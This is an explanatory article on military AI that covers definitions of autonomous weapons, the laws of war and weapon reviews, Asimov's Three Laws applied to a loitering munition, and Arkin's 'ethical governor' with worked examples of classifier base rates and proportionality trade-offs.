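# Military Uses of AI and the Difficulty of Enforcing Ethical Rules on Them

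## What autonomous weapons are and what rules already apply to them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs, from sorting satellite pictures to steering drones. The most disputed use is in autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some definitions cover weapons as old as the naval mines that states restricted in 1907. For more than a decade, governments, military officers, campaigners and, more recently, AI companies have argued over what autonomous weapons should be allowed to do and how to make armies follow those limits. The laws of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, apply to these weapons as to any other.

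Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, divides military AI into systems that support a human decision and systems that act without one, and concedes that the division is crude. Decision-support software analyses intelligence, finds and tracks possible targets, diagnoses equipment faults, and proposes courses of action along with their risks. Systems that act alone include autonomous weapons and programs that attack an enemy's computer networks without further instruction. Navigation software is hard to classify this way, because a drone that steers itself to a point on the map acts alone but chooses only its route.

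A targeting-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. For example, a program might analyze drone footage and give an officer a list of forty buildings. The officer picks one and an aircraft bombs it, perhaps with a bomb that contains no AI. No attack happens unless the officer approves it, whereas an autonomous weapon that somebody has switched on can strike even if nobody is watching. This difference becomes much smaller if the officer approves all forty buildings without reading the list.

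### Old weapons in a new category

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based body that promotes the laws of war, defines these weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as ones that need no further human action to strike once a person has activated them. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound, weight or radio signals. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when they match.

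Nothing in that sequence requires AI. A landmine has a sensor (the pressure plate) and a target profile (enough weight), so the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. It also counts close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that shoot down missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit, count too. One loitering munition, the Israeli Harpy, detects enemy radar and dives onto the transmitter. It dates from the early 1990s, as Tan notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

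Unlike someone firing a rifle or dropping a guided bomb, the person who activates one of these weapons does not choose the particular object that will trigger it, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will strike. Most of the legal difficulty starts with this gap in the user's knowledge.

Mines aside, armies have so far generally used autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, according to the ICRC. They use them mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. Many of the weapons are stationary. But the ICRC says these limits are weakening as armies invest in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and weapons that can attack a wider range of targets.

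### The human and the loop

Soldiers and lawyers often sort weapons by where a person is relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and firing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these positions to the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The primer's example is the "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself to a target that an operator has picked. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. A ship-defence gun in automatic mode works this way, while an operator watches the screen and can halt the firing. The Harpy has the human out of the loop, because after launch nobody confirms the target radar before it dives.

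The labels describe a mode of operation better than they describe a weapon. Scharre, who led the drafting of the directive's first version, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a commentary on the directive, that the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air-defence system both have modes with varying levels of autonomy. A crew can therefore move from in the loop to on the loop by changing a setting. The ICRC also raises the case of a weapon that selects and strikes targets too fast for an operator to intervene, which leaves the operator nominally on the loop but unable to stop a strike.

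### Which weapons count

Definitions of autonomous weapons differ on whether to include whole classes of weapon. Mines are the simplest case, since the ICRC counts them but the Pentagon's directive leaves them out.

Human selection is harder to judge when the target is a group. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous, which keeps it out of the stricter category, if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Tan gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether a person has selected those targets. Tan thinks that the chain of human judgment has arguably broken by then, and the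 directive does not specify how tightly an operator must define a group.

Diplomats in Geneva ran into the same problem. In September 2026 they were finishing a working definition of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss them. In a United Nations transcript of the session, made by speech recognition, the chair explains that a "specific group of targets" is one determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a formation they have identified. Naming only a class, such as any armoured vehicle, and letting the system work out which objects in it to attack does not exclude the weapon from the definition. On this reading, the case of "any armoured vehicle" is clear, though Tan's scattered tanks are still borderline.

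The chair also addressed whether a system's intended purpose should matter. The definition depends on what a system can do, and the group did not adopt proposals to base it on what the makers designed the system to do. This matters for a drone like the Altius, which, according to Tan, operators run with more human control than it needs. Such a drone may well fall under a definition based on capability, though one based on actual use would exclude it.

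The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the CCW's group of governmental experts, describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. The word "identify" had been dropped from the text and was then restored. Some participants feared that it would narrow the definition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a bulletin from a disarmament group that follows the talks, and the chair's team added a subparagraph to address the concern. The fear is reasonable, because each function in the list is another condition a weapon has to meet, and a manufacturer could argue that a munition that merely reacts to heat has not identified anything.

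On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had called the draft definition workable and urged states not to narrow it. The definition is still only a working one, and Turkey stated for the record that it considers the wording descriptive and that it does not limit future understandings. The agreement does not oblige the Pentagon to change its own categories.

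### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Apart from the treaties on mines, the laws of war contain no rules written for autonomous weapons. The main rules that apply to these weapons are three general rules on attacks. All three appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC also treats them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

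The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. It also protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and a related rule protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A target's status can change. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front, but not once it returns to its ordinary route. A tank is a military object "by nature" and generally stays one, so the ICRC considers such objects safer targets. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to be triggered by a merchant ship, but one that targets the utility trucks enemy soldiers drive may well hit similar trucks used by fleeing civilians.

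People are harder to classify than trucks. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. The law also has no agreed signal of surrender that engineers could program in, since some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC concludes that it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants a treaty to forbid weapons that do so. This ban would be new law, because existing law forbids particular attacks on people, and a state may claim that its weapon can avoid those attacks.

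Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The law gives no formula for this comparison. A commander has to make it before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, and must include indirect harm, such as the effect on a hospital of a strike that cuts its power. An autonomous weapon makes both sides of the comparison harder to estimate, because the commander does not know who will be near the target when the strike comes or how much the target will matter by then. The comparison is easier when the strikes are part of one larger attack. An air force that sends loitering munitions against several radars, for example, can weigh each strike in light of the whole attack on the enemy's air defences.

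The rules on precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians. Attackers must check the target, choose the means that will do the least harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military needs. The ICRC infers that an army may have to forgo an autonomous weapon if it could instead use one that a person can stop in time. But a 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argues that automated targeting can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Where that is true, the duty to choose the least harmful means favours automation.

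All three rules require a person's judgment, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to make that judgment before activating it. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, though it acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. On its reading, the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that it is active. This standard is demanding, but it keeps a person answerable for each strike. It also explains why the ICRC wants limits on area, duration and number of strikes. A user can think through the few possibilities for a gun that guards a ship on the open sea for ten minutes, but nobody could do so for a swarm that spends a day over a city.

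### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Part of the legal check therefore takes place in peacetime. Reviewers can reject the weapon or set conditions on its use, and might, for instance, allow it on the open sea but not in towns.

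The article does not specify who must conduct the review. Buchan explains that a standing committee, a single official or even a commander in the field may do it, provided the reviewer has the legal expertise and understands the weapon well enough to follow the test results. AI makes the second requirement harder to meet, because developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does. The ICRC also holds that the state must review a weapon again if learning software changes how the weapon selects its targets.

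Compliance looks poor. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Some states may conduct reviews without disclosing them, but a great many would have to be doing so to account for the gap.

Several military powers are not parties to the protocol. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The United States and Israel review their new weapons anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and expressly denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, so in its own view it could stop without breaching that article. Buchan thinks these states still have a narrower duty. The Geneva Conventions oblige every party to ensure respect for the laws of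 war, and a state can hardly do that if it fields a weapon without first checking whether it can be used lawfully.

Even states bound by Article 36 review their own weapons, and the article provides for no outside inspector or penalty. The rules on attacks are also hard to enforce, because whether a strike was proportionate depends on what the commander knew and expected to gain, and the attacker holds most of that evidence. Article 90 of the protocol provides for an international commission that can enquire into alleged violations. But a state that accepts the commission's authority in advance does so only towards other states that have also accepted it, as Andorra's declaration in the Dutch government's treaty database illustrates.

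Every attempt to put rules on military AI, whether through code, a contract or a treaty, raises the questions of who outside the army concerned can see that it has broken a rule, and who can penalize it for doing so.

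## Asimov's Three Laws and what armies want from robots

The best-known attempt to build rules into a machine is fictional. In 1940 the American writer Isaac Asimov and his editor, John W. Campbell, worked out three laws to govern the robots in Asimov's stories. They first appeared together in the 1942 short story "Runaround".

The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by failing to act. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law. In the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, Asimov added a Zeroth Law that outranks all three and extends the First Law's protection to humanity as a whole.

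*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a two-part article for computer professionals, treats Asimov's stories as a thought experiment in controlling machines. In the stories, engineers build the laws into a robot's brain so that it physically cannot break them. This would make enforcement easy, because nobody would have to catch or punish robots for disobeying.

Most of the plots, though, are about the laws going wrong. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury give a robot called Speedy a weakly worded order to fetch some selenium. A toxic gas near the selenium threatens the robot. Speedy backs away until the danger fades, then turns round to follow the order again. It ends up circling at the distance where the Second and Third Laws balance. The men break the deadlock by putting themselves in danger, which triggers the First Law.

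In other plots, the laws stay the same but the definition of "human" changes. The people of the planet Solaria teach their robots that only someone with a Solarian accent is human, so the robots can kill foreigners without breaking the First Law. In *The Naked Sun*, a detective points out that one robot could poison a glass of milk and another could serve it, with neither aware of the murder. He also worries that a warship with a robot brain and no crew might assume that all other ships are empty too, and destroy ships full of people.

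### A loitering munition under the Three Laws

If an army built Asimov's laws into a loitering munition and ordered it to attack the crew of an enemy tank, the First Law would forbid the attack and outrank the order. The First Law also forbids a robot from allowing humans to come to harm through inaction. If a second drone from the same side were about to hit the crew, the munition would even have to warn them or get in the way.

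If the tank is about to fire on somebody, the munition does harm by striking it and allows harm by not striking it. The philosopher Tom Sorell makes this point in Robohub's *Asimov’s laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (2017), where he says that a drone that kills attackers to save its side's citizens both follows and breaks the First Law.

Asimov's later stories let robots injure a few people to save more, and one robot explains that they "go by numbers". A munition that followed this rule might kill a crew of three to save a platoon of thirty. It would also defend an enemy company of a hundred against that same platoon, so no army would buy it. The Zeroth Law, which protects humanity as a whole, does not help either. Both sides in a war tend to believe that humanity would gain from their victory, so the munition would have to decide which side ought to win.

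Clarke notes that Asimov's laws give no one's orders priority, not even those of a robot's owner. The Second Law would therefore require the munition to obey if the tank crew radioed it and told it to fly away. If its operator then ordered it back, it would face two orders of equal weight and might get stuck, as Speedy did. Asimov's more advanced robots escape such deadlocks by choosing unpredictably, which would be little better in a weapon.

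The Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself, is a poor fit for a weapon that destroys itself when it hits its target. Orders outrank self-preservation, so without the First Law the weapon would obey a clear order to dive. But if its order were vaguer, say to search a valley full of anti-aircraft guns, it might stay at the edge. Armies are buying self-destroying weapons in bulk. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reports the US defense secretary's forecast of hundreds of thousands of "one-way attack systems" that year and millions in later years.

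### Singer, Sawyer and the question of money

Peter W. Singer, an American strategist who writes about military robots (not the philosopher Peter Singer), observed on the website of Brookings, a Washington research institute, that every roboticist knows the Three Laws by heart. His *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009) argues that they are nevertheless useless as a guide to real machines. The laws are a plot device, and nobody knew how to program them. Singer's main objection is that the military, which pays for much of the research in robotics, wants the opposite of what the laws demand: robots that can kill, that will not take orders from just anybody (his example is Osama bin Laden), and that act without regard for their own survival.

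Language models now take instructions in English, which makes one objection to Asimov's laws dated. Singer quotes the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who asked how anyone could program rules written in English. But a model that can parse "harm no human" must still determine from its sensors whether anyone is in a tank.

Asimov's First Law conflicts with what armies want from robots, because a weapon that may not hurt anyone is useless. The other two laws conflict with it only in part. The Second Law requires obedience, which armies also want, but only to their own chain of command. The Third Law requires self-preservation, which armies have reason to want in an expensive robot but not in a cheap drone that carries a warhead.

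The science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer had reached much the same conclusion earlier. *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (Sawyer, 1991) argues that there will never be a general law against harming people while the military funds so much AI and robotics research, because the funders are looking for ways to harm the other side. *Robot Ethics* (Sawyer, 2007), an editorial in the journal *Science*, observes that South Korea, Japan and a European research network were all working on ethical guidelines for robots while the United States was not, and suggests that this may be because the military buys so many American robots.

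Both writers rely on a premise about funding that no longer holds for AI as a whole. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that five technology companies were set to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts planned spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion.

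For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for its drone initiative, Oliverio reports. It also requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Even if these requests do not overlap, they total about a seventh of the commercial figure.

Congress must also approve the money the Pentagon requests. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon sought up to $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon requested mandatory funds for drones and AI, which come from outside the regular annual spending bills. The regular bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including $3 billion for the group.

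The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that without the extra money the department would consider giving up some traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

The commercial total pays for infrastructure, not robots, so the comparison counts against Sawyer's claim about AI more than against Singer's about robotics. The conclusion doesn't depend on who paid for the underlying research, because the customer for an armed drone is an army, and the army wants it to be able to kill. Commercial money would not bring the First Law back either. Sawyer points out that the tobacco, car and nuclear industries all resisted safeguards from outside, and that none of them accepted an absolute rule against causing harm. But commercial money does change the seller's position, since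 a company with plenty of other customers depends less on a military contract and can attach conditions to it, as the AI company Anthropic did.

### Attempts to repair the laws

Clarke asked what further laws the robots in the stories would need to behave as they do. Clarke's list includes a rule that a robot may not act unless the laws govern its actions, and another that it may not help build a robot free of them. Robots must also obey the robots placed over them unless a higher law forbids it, which would suit a swarm of drones with a leader. But the First Law stays on the list, subject only to the Zeroth, so the munition still may not attack the tank.

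Clarke did not think the longer list was a success. Each addition brings more terms to define and conflicts to resolve, and a political process to agree on such laws would probably produce "fuzzy generalities" that no programmer could use.

Someone would also have to check that a robot really contains the laws, and find any changes before they caused harm. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", officials order robots built without the inaction clause because ordinary ones keep rushing to rescue people from harmless doses of radiation. A robot with the shortened law could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Clarke considers it impossible to devise an effective compliance test for complex military systems, which have to work in hostile surroundings. An enemy can jam and deceive a weapon in ways its testers did not anticipate.

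In 2009, Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University considered the First Law an anachronism, because armies had already put weapons on robots. They also thought the First Law made the wrong party responsible. Legally, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is responsible for what it does.

Their own first law therefore applies to people, who may not deploy a robot unless it and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second law requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. The third requires that a robot have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can hand over control smoothly when someone else needs to take it.

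These laws work much better in the tank example. The munition can ignore the crew's radio messages, because enemy soldiers have no role that entitles them to give it orders. If the situation becomes confusing, the munition should pass control back to its operator, which requires a working link. The attack is permissible if it meets the highest legal standards, which in war are presumably the laws of war.

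These standards are harder to enforce on weapons because a state reviews its own, whereas a regulator can keep an unsafe hospital robot off the market. Murphy and Woods suggest that robots carry recorders, like the black boxes in aircraft, so that investigators can reconstruct what a machine was doing when something went wrong. This would help outsiders only if the army handed over the recording.

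*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that both Asimov's laws and the alternatives assume a robot can make moral decisions, when those decisions depend on the human and the machine together. This criticism fits Asimov's laws, but it applies less well to Murphy and Woods's first law, which places the duty on the people who deploy the robot. It applies better to their second law, because a robot has to recognize people's roles to respond to them appropriately.

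In September 2010, two British public research funders brought together experts in technology, law, industry and the arts, who drafted five principles. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints them with the group's commentary. The group considers Asimov's laws inappropriate, chiefly because they set rules for robots' behaviour as if robots were people. It argues that the rules should bind the humans who design, sell and use robots.

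The first principle is the closest to Asimov. Under it, designers should not make a robot whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure people, "except in the interests of national security". Bryson (2016) explains the exception in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*. Most of those present had pacifist leanings and would have preferred an outright ban. But armies already used robots as weapons, and the group feared that principles that opened with an obvious falsehood would have less influence. Bryson adds that people generally regard an unenforceable law as of doubtful value, or even harmful.

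The group was candid about what it could achieve, but the national security exception exempts all military robots from the rule. The principles do not define national security, so a government could use the exception to justify almost any weapon. In *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill* (2017), the roboticist Noel Sharkey attacked the exception on ethical and legal grounds. Bryson's defence is that the rule still keeps armed robots out of civilian life. The group even struck out a phrase that would have let owners give their robots means of self-defence, such as a built-in taser against thieves.

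The rule later appeared in BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, and the news site Digital Trends quotes it from there without the exception. But the standard only gives designers guidelines and does not bind an army.

The fifth principle may be more useful to anyone who wants to control military robots. Under it, people should always be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars. It has no exception for national security. If it were applied to the munition, the person responsible for the attack would be on record before the launch.

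### Military robots that fit the laws

Many military robots don't conflict with Asimov's laws. A bomb-disposal robot is close to the ideal, since it keeps people from harm, obeys orders, and is put in danger only to protect people. The National Interest's *The Third Offset Must Update Asimov's Laws of Robotics* names surveillance, deliveries and casualty evacuation as more practical near-term uses than autonomous killing.

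Such uses account for just over half of the Pentagon's $53.6 billion request, with $14.4 billion for defence against unmanned systems and $13.5 billion for "contested logistics", which means moving supplies under threat of attack. Shooting down a drone injures nobody on board. A supply robot need not injure anyone either, though the ammunition it delivers may be used to do so. Sorell also suggests that armies with drones might greatly reduce the loss of life in war, partly because robots would be destroyed in place of soldiers.

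Robots designed for harmless purposes can still be used to hurt people. In 2016 police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive that killed a gunman. The British first principle would not have prevented this even without its exception, because it covers what robots are designed for and not how people later use them. The commentary acknowledges that a creative user could probably use any robot for violence.

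Some people defend the laws as an ideal for designers. Clarke suggests treating them as guidelines for the people who design, test and maintain robotic systems, which avoids the problem of getting a machine to understand them. Asimov thought similar rules were already implicit in the design of ordinary tools, which should be safe to use, do their job and not fall apart.

Bristol Robotics Laboratory has adopted something close to the First Law for its staff. Its *Code of Conduct on Applications of Robotics* rules out support for any work whose purpose is to harm humans, including robotic weapons. People can follow this rule today, and the laboratory can enforce it by turning down projects. But the rule binds only that laboratory, and an army can take its project elsewhere.

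### From "no harm" to "no unlawful harm"

The simplest way to adapt the First Law to a weapon is to protect fewer people. *The National Interest* expects armies to replace the word "human" with "friend", which would extend the systems that already help forces avoid shooting their own side. Engineers could approximate this rule fairly well, since friendly vehicles can carry transmitters. But civilians and enemy soldiers who have surrendered don't have them. The robots of Solaria in Asimov's fiction followed a similar rule, using a person's accent instead of a radio signal to decide whom to protect.

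A more defensible amendment would forbid a robot to harm people unlawfully. The munition could then attack the tank, because the tank is a military object and its crew are combatants. But suppose two people climb out of the tank as the munition approaches. The law protects them if they are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but not if they are moving to a better firing position. Or suppose the tank has stopped beside an apartment block. Somebody then has to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military value of destroying the tank. The amendment settles neither case, because what counts as unlawful depends on the laws of war, and applying them requires human judgment.

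The inaction clause becomes even stranger, because a robot that must prevent unlawful harm must also prevent its own side from causing it. A munition that classified a neighbouring unit's strike as disproportionate would have to interfere. Some victims of war would welcome such a machine, but it is hard to imagine a commander using one.

The other possibility is for the user to make the judgment before launch. The ICRC holds that the law already requires this, so the amended First Law would add nothing to the user's duties and would not change how the machine operates. An army that wants the machine itself to apply the rule needs software that can tell a lawful attack from an unlawful one. Engineers have tried to write it, and the ASIMOV programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has looked for ways to measure how well such systems perform.

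## The ethical governor: programming the laws of war into a weapon

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to write such software. In 2006 he proposed the project to the US Army's research office and received a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He spent the first year on a survey of soldiers, roboticists and policy makers, the second on a design and the third on a prototype. The army had a practical interest in the result. In *Governing Lethal Behavior*, Briggs (2010) quotes a 2007 solicitation in which the army expected armed unmanned systems to be "extremely common" in future battles and wanted developers to consider fully autonomous attacks.

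Arkin's 2007 technical report describes a design with four components, and a 2009 book covers it in more detail. The central component is the "ethical governor", which checks each attack just before the weapon fires. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Of the other three, one builds limits into the robot's ordinary behaviour, another restricts its weapons after unexpected harm, and the third tells operators what they are taking responsibility for. The book's publisher, Routledge, quotes Arkin's hypothesis that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers now do, but the design could succeed or fail as engineering whether or not that hypothesis is right.

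### The check before firing

Let *P* be the set of everything the robot can do, and *P*<sub>lethal</sub> the part of it that uses lethal force. The laws of war and the mission's orders divide *P*<sub>lethal</sub> into a permitted subset and a forbidden one, which Arkin calls *P*<sub>l-ethical</sub> and *P*<sub>l-unethical</sub>. The robot's control software responds to a situation by proposing an action, ρ. The governor has to guarantee that

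$$\rho \notin P_{\text{l-unethical}}$$

If the proposed attack falls in the forbidden subset, the governor replaces it with the "null response", so the weapon doesn't fire. The operator and the robot's planning software receive the reason.

Nobody can list every permitted attack in advance, so the governor sorts attacks with a set of constraints, *C*. Each constraint has a logical condition, a description in plain English, a note of its legal origin, and a switch that turns it on or off. One of them forbids attacks on cultural property. Its condition is true when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Arkin told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases".

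The ethical governor stores constraints from the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires two people's permission. Its short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may fire during a particular mission. These rules can forbid or require an attack.

Before the check starts, somebody must have authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The governor then works through four conditions:

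1. The robot's sensors must identify the target with enough certainty. The perception software assigns a certainty λ to a label such as "combatant", and λ must reach a threshold τ that people set before the mission.
2. Every active prohibition must be false.
3. At least one active obligation must be true.
4. The governor must find a way of attacking that does an acceptable amount of collateral damage.

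In Arkin's notation the prohibitions form the set *C*<sub>Forbidden</sub> and the obligations *C*<sub>Obligate</sub>, so the first three conditions are

$$\lambda \ge \tau, \qquad \forall c \in C_{\text{Forbidden}}: c \text{ is false}, \qquad \exists c \in C_{\text{Obligate}}: c \text{ is true}$$

The third condition is stricter than the law. An army may attack a lawful target at any time, but a robot with this governor fires only if its orders require it to, and otherwise continues its mission.

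For the fourth condition, the governor starts with the most effective weapon on board and tests every release point from which it would destroy the target. It discards the points that would break a prohibition and, from the rest, keeps the one with the least estimated "carnage", which combines casualties with damage to buildings. A table then gives the most collateral damage allowed for the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the best release point would exceed that limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the robot does not fire. Arkin's team described the values in the table as purely hypothetical.

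### A convoy beside a hospital

The team tested the prototype in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs patrols an area with orders to attack small enemy convoys. No high-priority targets are in the area, so the convoys have a military necessity of 2. The drone finds a convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. For the test, the control software proposes attacking any enemy it identifies.

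The convoy is inside the permitted zone, no prohibition applies to it, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is true, so the governor moves on to choosing a weapon. In the team's invented figures, a Hellfire has a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers civilians within 20 feet. The bomb has a 90% chance and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet. The governor tries the bomb first because it is more effective. It rejects release points where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and eventually finds one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. Level 2 allows low collateral damage, so the drone drops the bomb.

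The same table would have forbidden that attack if the convoy had been rated 1 instead of 2, so the safety of the people in the taxi depends on a number that an officer enters before the flight.

In another scenario, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The prohibition is based on the location, not the funeral, so although the decision looks like moral restraint, the same rule would not have protected the mourners in an open field.

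The simulator supplied the hospital's location and identified the hostile vehicles for the drone. Arkin's team acknowledged that the research rests on the "major assumption" that robots will be able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of war.

### After an attack, and when people overrule the machine

A separate component, the ethical adaptor, restricts the robot's weapons when attacks cause more collateral damage than the governor predicted. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe this line of work as giving robots "moral emotions". The adaptor tracks a number that Arkin calls guilt. After each attack, any collateral damage beyond the forecast raises the number, which cannot fall during a mission. When it passes a threshold, the robot loses a group of weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, *P*<sub>l-ethical</sub> becomes the empty set and the robot may not use lethal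 force.

If the bomb in the convoy scenario killed ten people in the apartment building, the drone might lose the use of its second bomb but keep its missiles. The mechanism is a sensible way to restrain a machine whose forecasts are wrong. But it works only if the drone can count the dead from the air, and a drone that misclassified civilians as combatants before the strike will probably do so again afterwards.

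Operators can stop an attack the governor permits or force one it has blocked. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan examine these overrides, along with a "responsibility advisor" that briefs operators before a mission. Communications of the ACM reports that the design sends a message to military lawyers, who work for the same army as the operators, so that they can review an override later.

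### One hundred combatants among ten thousand people

Noel Sharkey became the most persistent technical critic of the ethical governor. He argued that a robot can use sensors to detect a person but not to determine whether that person is a civilian. Programmers also lack a usable definition of a civilian, because Additional Protocol I defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Soldiers fighting insurgents without uniforms rely on common sense and their reading of people's intentions, and Sharkey saw no prospect of a computer doing the same.

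Image recognition has improved enormously since then. But even a good classifier does badly when the thing it is looking for is rare. Suppose that 10,000 people live in a town and 100 of them are combatants. A classifier catches 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 10% of the civilians. It flags 90 combatants and 990 of the 9,900 civilians, 1,080 people in all. The chance that a flagged person is a combatant is

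$$\frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 9{,}900} = \frac{90}{1{,}080} \approx 8\%$$

The governor's certainty threshold does not automatically catch this mistake. If engineers test the classifier on a set of pictures in which half the people are combatants, 90% of the people it flags will be combatants. The engineers might then program the robot to assign λ = 0.9 to anyone it flags. With a threshold of 0.85, all 1,080 people flagged in the town would pass the first condition. The software needs an estimate of how common combatants are in that place, which is often what the army is trying to find out.

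A stricter classifier would help, but it would have to be far stricter for 90% of the people it flags to be combatants. It could flag only 10 civilians along with the 90 combatants, an error rate of about 0.1%.

Arkin's design also lets the robot manoeuvre and look again to become more certain. If the errors on each look were independent, a second look would leave 81 combatants and 99 civilians, and a third about 73 combatants and 10 civilians. But real errors are not independent, because a man carrying a long tool on his shoulder will look like a man with a rifle on every pass.

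The same classifier works very well at the front line. Among 1,000 people, 950 of them combatants, it flags 855 combatants and 5 civilians, so more than 99% of the people it flags are combatants. Whether a weapon can comply with the principle of distinction therefore depends as much on where its users send it as on its software.

### The missing exchange rate

Sharkey distinguished the easy proportionality problem of choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm to civilians from the hard one of deciding whether the target justifies the harm that remains. The governor solves the easy problem by searching through weapons and release points, at least when its information is right, but it takes its answer to the hard one from the table.

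Suppose that destroying a radar is worth 60 points of military advantage and that the strike would probably kill four civilians. If each civilian life counts for 10 points, the harm comes to 40 points and the strike may go ahead. If each life counts for 20 points, the harm comes to 80 and the weapon must hold its fire. The radar, the civilians and the forecast are the same in both cases. More generally, software of this kind permits an attack when

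$$A \ge r \times D$$

where *A* is the military advantage, *D* the expected number of civilian deaths and *r* the exchange rate between them. Here the verdict changes at *r* = 15. The law gives no value for *r* and no unit for *A*. Nor does it explain whether the rate should be the same for 400 deaths as for four. Arkin's table contains an exchange rate too, which the words "low", "medium" and "high" partly hide.

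*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that an autonomous weapon use simulated scenarios to work out for itself how much weight to give to protecting its own side and how much to proportionality, and then decide whether to fire. The proposal assumes that the weapon already has reliable scores for both. Designers would still shape the weights by choosing which scenarios to include and how to score the outcomes.

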